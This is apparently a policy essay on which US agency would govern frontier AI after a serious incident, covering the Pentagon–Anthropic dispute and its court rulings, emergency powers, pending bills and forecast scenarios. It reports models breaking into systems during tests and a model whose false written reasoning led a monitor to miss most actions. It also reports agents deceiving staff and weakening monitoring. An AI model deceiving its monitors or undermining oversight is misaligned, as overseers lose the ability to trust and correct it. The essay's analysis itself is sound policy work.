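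An agency also can't rely on the reasons a model gives for its actions. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors over the Mythos 5 records. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated, and flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

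### How rare is rare?

A reliability standard of the kind NIST might write would usually set an acceptable failure rate. The three incidents Anthropic reported in July came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Claude would have passed a standard that allowed one serious failure in 10,000 runs. In the British test, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five.

The difference comes largely from the conditions. Most of Anthropic's runs probably never combined the three that caused trouble: an open connection, mixed signs about whether the setting was real, and no solution inside the exercise. Anthropic had never tested for that combination before release. A tester can make almost any model look reliable by adding enough easy runs to the average, so a useful standard has to state the conditions as well as the rate.

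Small tests, by contrast, can miss rare failures. If the British institute had seen no failures in its 43 runs, it could have been 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate was below about 7 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. AI testers can complete that many short runs more easily than a missile program can complete 3,000 launches, but Anthropic's incidents each unfolded over roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

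### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The models in the break-ins didn't stop when they should have, but in 2026 the Pentagon worried mainly that a model might stop too early.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses," and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing law.

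The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a February 24 meeting where Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally applied the label, which shut Claude out of Pentagon systems.

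Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war, so the Pentagon would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile company. Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) connects this complaint about the executive to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said it had no objection to that use.

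The memo comes close to describing an alignment problem when it warns of hidden biases and of "drift," in which a model's behavior gets worse over time. But it presents these mainly as things a hostile supplier might cause. Mythos 5 behaved badly though no one at Anthropic wanted it to, and the same could happen with a model from a supplier the Pentagon trusts.

### What the courts decided

The two main rulings reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black box model. Lin also noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

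On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second label, which Hegseth had issued under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He reasoned that even if Anthropic had no access to a deployed model, the Pentagon would eventually need newer versions, each shaped by the company's training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive acts like sabotage and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

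The rulings are partly compatible because Lin applied a narrower law about sabotage by an adversary, but they conflict on free speech. Katsas, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million despite its years of safety advocacy, and acted only when negotiations failed. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would. The case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

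### Is a refusal a safeguard or a defect?

The two limits at the center of the dispute were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on the Pentagon's systems and could not see how the military used Claude. Separately, the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users wanted done (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Everyone involved seems to have treated those refusals as a defect.

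The Pentagon has a serious argument that people could die if a model refused to help in wartime. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. There is also a democratic argument that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can count on.

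But the military builds refusals into its own weapons. Since the 1960s, American nuclear weapons have had locks that stop them from working without a code. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, says that a weapon unable to stay within its commander's intentions should end the attack or get a person's input before continuing. The internal research model did something similar when it identified its target as real and stopped. Hegseth objected to a company holding a "veto power" over operations, so a defense owner would probably keep the refusals its own commanders had chosen and remove the ones a supplier had added.

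That division works for limits that someone can write down in advance. It is harder to apply when a model stops because something seems wrong, since a commander may not know for hours whether the model was right. An owner that punished every such stop could train models to explain away warning signs. Mythos 5 makes this plausible, because Anthropic chose a version that its employees found more usable and less likely to ask questions. The Pentagon could make the same mistake for military reasons, though there is no public evidence that it has.

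Its long experience testing weapons could help. In 1983 Congress created an office, separate from the people developing the weapons, to oversee realistic tests, and major weapons generally can't go into full production until the office has reported. The 2023 directive also requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and defines an "unintended engagement" as an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. Military testers therefore already have a category for machines that do the wrong thing without enemy interference, which is close to what happened in the break-ins, apart from the use of force.

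Testing has not always caught such failures. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot had misidentified the British plane as an enemy missile. The testing office is also weaker now, because cuts Hegseth ordered in May 2025 removed about half its staff.

The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with that of people and earlier baselines. These prompts should reveal a model that refuses too much, but to find one that refuses too little, testers would have to run it unsupervised for a day on an impossible task, with a restriction it could bypass, and give it the top score for stopping.

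## Who would get frontier AI after a worse incident?

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-ins of 2026, and no agency gained binding power over a developer because of them. If a frontier model helped kill people or black out a city, officials would want to act within hours, using existing laws. Congress would decide on a lasting arrangement months later, perhaps by adopting a bill that has already been drafted.

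### What could the government do within days?

No federal law clearly lets an official order a developer to switch off a model for Americans, so the government would have to rely on narrower powers.

| Power | Who holds it | What it could do quickly | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce, through the Bureau of Industry and Security | Require a license before foreigners use a model | American users, and copies people have already downloaded |
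| Emergency economic powers | The president, often through the Treasury | Freeze a foreign attacker's assets and ban business with it | Threats that start inside the United States |
| Defense Production Act | The president, who can delegate it | Demand a developer's records, or put the government's orders first | Models that the government wants stopped, not supplied |
| Procurement bans | The Pentagon for its suppliers, CISA for civilian agencies' systems | Remove a model from government computers | Private customers |
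| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission | Demand documents and testimony, or ask a court to stop a practice | Harm that involves no deception or unfair treatment of consumers |
| Criminal law | The Justice Department, through the FBI | Search and seize computers with a warrant | Harm that nobody committed a crime to cause |

Export controls took Fable offline for everyone in June only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked nationality could comply with the same export-control letter and keep serving Americans, including an American attacker.

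The emergency economic law exempts "informational materials," a term that traditionally covers items such as books and films. Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit over Fable that the exemption also covers AI models. Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any power of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, that doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs. Rasser thinks a clear statute may become the only durable basis for federal action on AI. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, likewise concludes that authority to restrict AI research must come from Congress.

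The Defense Production Act is a little more promising. Lawfare looked for a law that would let a president require model testing and quickly dismissed emergency economic powers and the Communications Act of 1934, leaving only the Defense Production Act. But Congress let its key provisions lapse in 2025, so a president might not have that power when he needs it.

A legally doubtful order can work for long enough to matter. Commerce, for example, lifted the June controls before any court had ruled on them. A request by phone might work even faster. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on September 25 it paused training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither such an order nor a phone call would help much if the attacker were running a stolen or open-weight model.

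The Federal Trade Commission is slower. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That investigation may establish whether the companies misled customers about safety, but it was not meant to stop a model that is doing damage now.

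### Where the waiting plans would put authority

Most of the plans in Congress would give frontier AI to the Commerce Department. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write Commerce's CAISI into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the center no power over developers and would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it can hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it.

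The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it inside Commerce, where it would license and oversee the auditors that every frontier company would have to hire. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override many state AI laws for three years. Transformer found that this provision was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

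Obernolte and Trahan then tried to pass parts of it separately. On July 23 they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to Commerce. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to his office.

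In October Anthropic circulated its own draft, which also put Commerce in charge. Commerce could ask a federal court to block a model, but only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The June jailbreak probably would not have met that threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make it harder to block models than it is under current law. Anthropic promised to reconsider the thresholds.

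The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would put frontier AI under a new department. According to Reason, the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development, and establish a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because the department would be set up to enforce a ban, it would have no duty to promote the industry and would avoid the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict. It would also take the longest to set up, and could hardly be ready for the incident that led Congress to create it.

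Martijn Rasser's proposal is the most detailed about emergencies. He wants Congress to make CAISI an independent security review agency and to write into law a separate power to act on its findings. New frontier models would get a 30-day review before release. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. More serious problems could lead to limits on who has access, and only an acute national security threat would bring an emergency order.

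Rasser says 72 hours is enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had. That is plausible for a jailbreak, which a tester can try, but less plausible for a model that misbehaves on its own. Anthropic took about six weeks to correct its own explanation of the July break-ins.

ARI (2026), an advocacy group, proposes a similar regulator with an emergency power to address threats that its standards don't cover, subject to prompt court review. Third Way, a center-left think tank, considers letting CAISI decide which models are safe to release. It points out that CAISI would fit well beside Commerce's export bureau and could use classified information more easily than a private auditor. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes that an enlarged CAISI send emergency assessments straight to the president and the National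 Security Council. That arrangement might have given CAISI's testers more say in June.

### What has actually become law?

None of these plans has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

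The defense bill is different because Congress passes it every year. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 had passed in these bills. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the next one and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills on chip exports, and leaders expected to release the final text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the three would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, leaving Commerce less discretion over licenses.

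An AI provision that needs to pass quickly after an incident would probably go into a defense bill, which the armed services committees write. The 1998 satellite transfer also became law in a defense bill.

States already have binding rules, and they too gave the work to agencies created for other purposes. Under California's 2025 law, frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's disaster office. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, puts its AI office inside the department that supervises banks and insurers. Both laws rely on published safety plans, incident reports and fines. In September 2026, California also set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors. Florida has gone to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

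*Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Democrats' victory in November disrupted Republican plans to override such state laws. After an incident, a state attorney general might therefore be in court before Congress has held a hearing.

### Would a new agency be captured?

The usual objection to an AI regulator is that the companies would come to control it, or that the president would use it against enemies. Both have happened to other agencies. The Commerce Secretary can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will, and Rasser concedes to critics that the center is currently too politicized to regulate anyone.

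Rasser replies that the current system is already captured, because in June officials acted on one company's private complaint about another without independent testing or a public record. He concludes that any agency would carry less risk than the current system.

That goes too far. Everyone noticed the June shutdown at once, and it lasted 18 days. A captured agency could approve weak safeguards for years while its approval reassured the public. If airlines would have been more suspicious of the 737 MAX without FAA certification, certifying the plane did more damage than leaving it uncertified would have.

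Rasser's protections are not equally strong. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders help only if courts stop a president from firing them. Funding from Congress instead of industry fees keeps the agency from depending on developers for money, but Congress and the president could underfund it, as they have been underfunding CISA. Rasser also wants several accredited evaluators to compete. If developers chose and paid them, an evaluator could win business by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had that incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later failed. The Great American AI Act's auditors could have the same problem, so the agency should assign the auditor or at least repeat some of the tests.

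The best protection on Rasser's list is a duty to publish unclassified findings. It works even under bad leaders, because outsiders can see what the agency examined and what it allowed.

### Four imagined incidents

The forecasts below are rough judgments based on the six factors and a few past cases. Each percentage is the chance that the named owner would have more control than any other agency two years after the incident. The first three forecasts cover frontier AI in general, and the last covers only military systems.

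| Incident | First responder | Likeliest lasting owner | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a model against banks or the power grid | The FBI and CISA, with the Treasury or the Energy Department | The NSA | Moderate, about 55% |
| Attackers use a model to help spread a disease | The health department and the FBI | CAISI, relying on the Energy Department's laboratories | Low, about 40% |
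| A developer's own agents cause large-scale damage | The developer, with CISA helping the victims | A new regulator built from CAISI, at first inside Commerce | Low, about 45% |
| A military AI system kills the wrong people | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | High, about 90% |

In the first three cases, White House staff would probably decide what to ask of the developer on the first day, whichever agency signed the letter.

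Suppose a criminal group uses an American model to find flaws in payment software, and several large banks can't process transactions for three days. The FBI would look for the attackers, CISA would help the banks, and the Treasury would worry about a run on deposits. If the group attacked the grid instead, the Energy Secretary could issue binding orders to power companies once the president declared a grid security emergency.

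Almost everyone would describe this as a cyberattack, which favors the NSA. The agency already decides which models are dangerously good at hacking, has the staff for that work, and could argue that the process failed because it was voluntary. A president who disliked regulation could still make testing compulsory and call it national defense. The armed services committees would gain from that and have a bill to which they could add the requirement.

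There are reasons to doubt this forecast. After earlier cyberattacks the government mostly added agencies, and in 1987 Congress took civilian computer security away from the NSA. Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, and the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee have asked for a better-funded CAISI and more testing at Energy's laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The Treasury would become a more likely choice if only banks were hit and Scott Bessent still had influence with the president, and the NSA would become less likely if it had tested the model and given no warning.

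**A biological attack.** Suppose dozens of people die from an engineered bacterium, and investigators find that the attacker had asked a model for help. As with the anthrax letters, health officials would probably start the investigation and the FBI would take it over. Investigators might need months to learn that AI was involved. The developer would have records of the conversations if the attacker used a commercial model, but there might be none if the attacker had downloaded an open one.

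It is hard to predict which agency would own frontier AI in the long run, because the relevant powers and staff are split among several. The health department regulates pathogens but not AI developers, CAISI borrows its biologists from Energy, and the NSA tests models only for hacking ability. After the anthrax letters, Congress built on existing programs. CAISI has the only existing program here, so it would probably get more money and perhaps the power to demand access. But Congress might decide that Energy's laboratories should own the testing, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal already propose. If the attacker had used an open model, Congress might leave AI developers alone and instead regulate the companies that make DNA to order. Evidence that a foreign government was behind the attack would make the defense agencies more likely to take over.

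**A developer's own agents.** Suppose agents running inside a company's data center spread through thousands of outside networks while looking for a way to finish a task, and hospitals lose patient records. Only the developer can see which agents are running and stop them all, and even the developer may find that difficult. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had tried to deceive staff and had taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring while doing internal coding work. Four days earlier, CAISI, the NSA and CISA had published ten voluntary practices for such incidents, including keeping monitoring systems out of agents' reach.

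Export controls and criminal law would both fit this case badly, and blame would fall on the developer and the White House, so there would be pressure to create a new power. The bills already written would give that power to Commerce, and this ready-made plan is the main reason to expect a regulator to start there.

The main obstacle to a bill is President Trump, who has opposed this kind of regulation and could veto it. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 they usually need to end debate and the 67 needed to override him. But the Senate voted 100 to 0 on airport screening a month after September 11, and enough deaths could have a similar effect. If few people die, another accord is more likely, and the White House would stay in charge. The NSA would have a better claim if officials succeeded in calling the event a cyberattack, or if an outsider turned out to have tampered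 with the agents.

**A military accident.** If a targeting system built on a frontier model misidentified a convoy and killed allied soldiers, the Pentagon would control the site, the records and the system. It would investigate itself, probably in secret, and might blame the supplier. The Army kept the Patriot missile system after its friendly-fire accidents in Iraq.

Congress would be more likely to order changes inside the Pentagon than to bring in a civilian agency. It could restore staff to the weapons testing office or use the committee on advanced AI that last year's defense bill called for (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). That could change if the accident killed civilians in the United States, or if the same fault appeared in the public version of the model. Even then, the Pentagon would probably keep control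 of its own systems, and the dispute would be over who tests the civilian ones.

### What would make the first arrangement last?

An emergency measure can last a long time if nobody has to decide to keep it. The law behind Commerce's export controls expired in August 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency economic powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

Staff make a transfer harder to undo mainly when there are many of them. No one seriously expected Congress to hand airport screening back to the FAA once TSA had tens of thousands of screeners. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30, few enough for a president to move in a week. The agency that took them would also lose its advantage if ten of them left for a developer.

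Classified facilities are harder to replace. An agency that tests models in secret needs secure buildings, computers approved for classified work and staff with clearances, and developers need cleared employees to work with it, all of which takes years to set up. Once companies were used to sending models to a secure NSA site, a civilian agency would have to offer an equivalent before they agreed to switch. This is presumably why Rasser wants his proposed agency to have a classified computing center from the start. It is also one reason to think that defense ownership, if it came first, would outlast the emergency.

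Congressional committees protect what they oversee, and the armed services committees can do so every year through the defense authorization bill. Businesses can also become defenders of the existing arrangement. If Congress required audits, the auditors would soon have customers, lobbyists and a reason to oppose any change. Companies that had already paid to comply would have a reason to oppose it too.

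Past arrangements have been reversed for several reasons. The medical stockpile returned to the health department because the people who ran it had never left, and satellite licensing returned to Commerce after years of complaints about lost sales. Congress overturned the NSA's authority over civilian computers in less than four years because a White House directive had threatened an existing committee's work. President Trump canceled President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. An agency whose authority over frontier AI rested only on an executive order, and which had borrowed staff and slow approvals, could lose that authority for any of these reasons.

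### The first months of 2027

The Super Intelligence Force's report is due around the beginning of February. The force's vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman and the government's personnel director. Their three agencies each have something to gain from the decision about who should own frontier AI, and may be rivals for it. None of the vice chairs is from Commerce. If an incident happened soon after the report came out, its recommendations would be the president's most readily available plan, even if they were written to solve a different problem.

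The new Congress will have met a few weeks earlier. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Without such a committee, a bill creating an AI agency might have to pass through several committees, each wanting to oversee the agency. A new House caucus on AI safety, with 26 founding members including seven Republicans, plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together quickly after an incident to brief lawmakers (Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*), but it can't write legislation as a committee does.

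Commerce may also start the year under congressional investigation over chip sales to China. After reports that the department had approved sales to Chinese firms with military ties, Jeffries promised an investigation of what he called a "corrupt abuse of power" by Lutnick and the department, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Democrats who want a civilian agency to own frontier AI might hesitate to give it to a department they were investigating.
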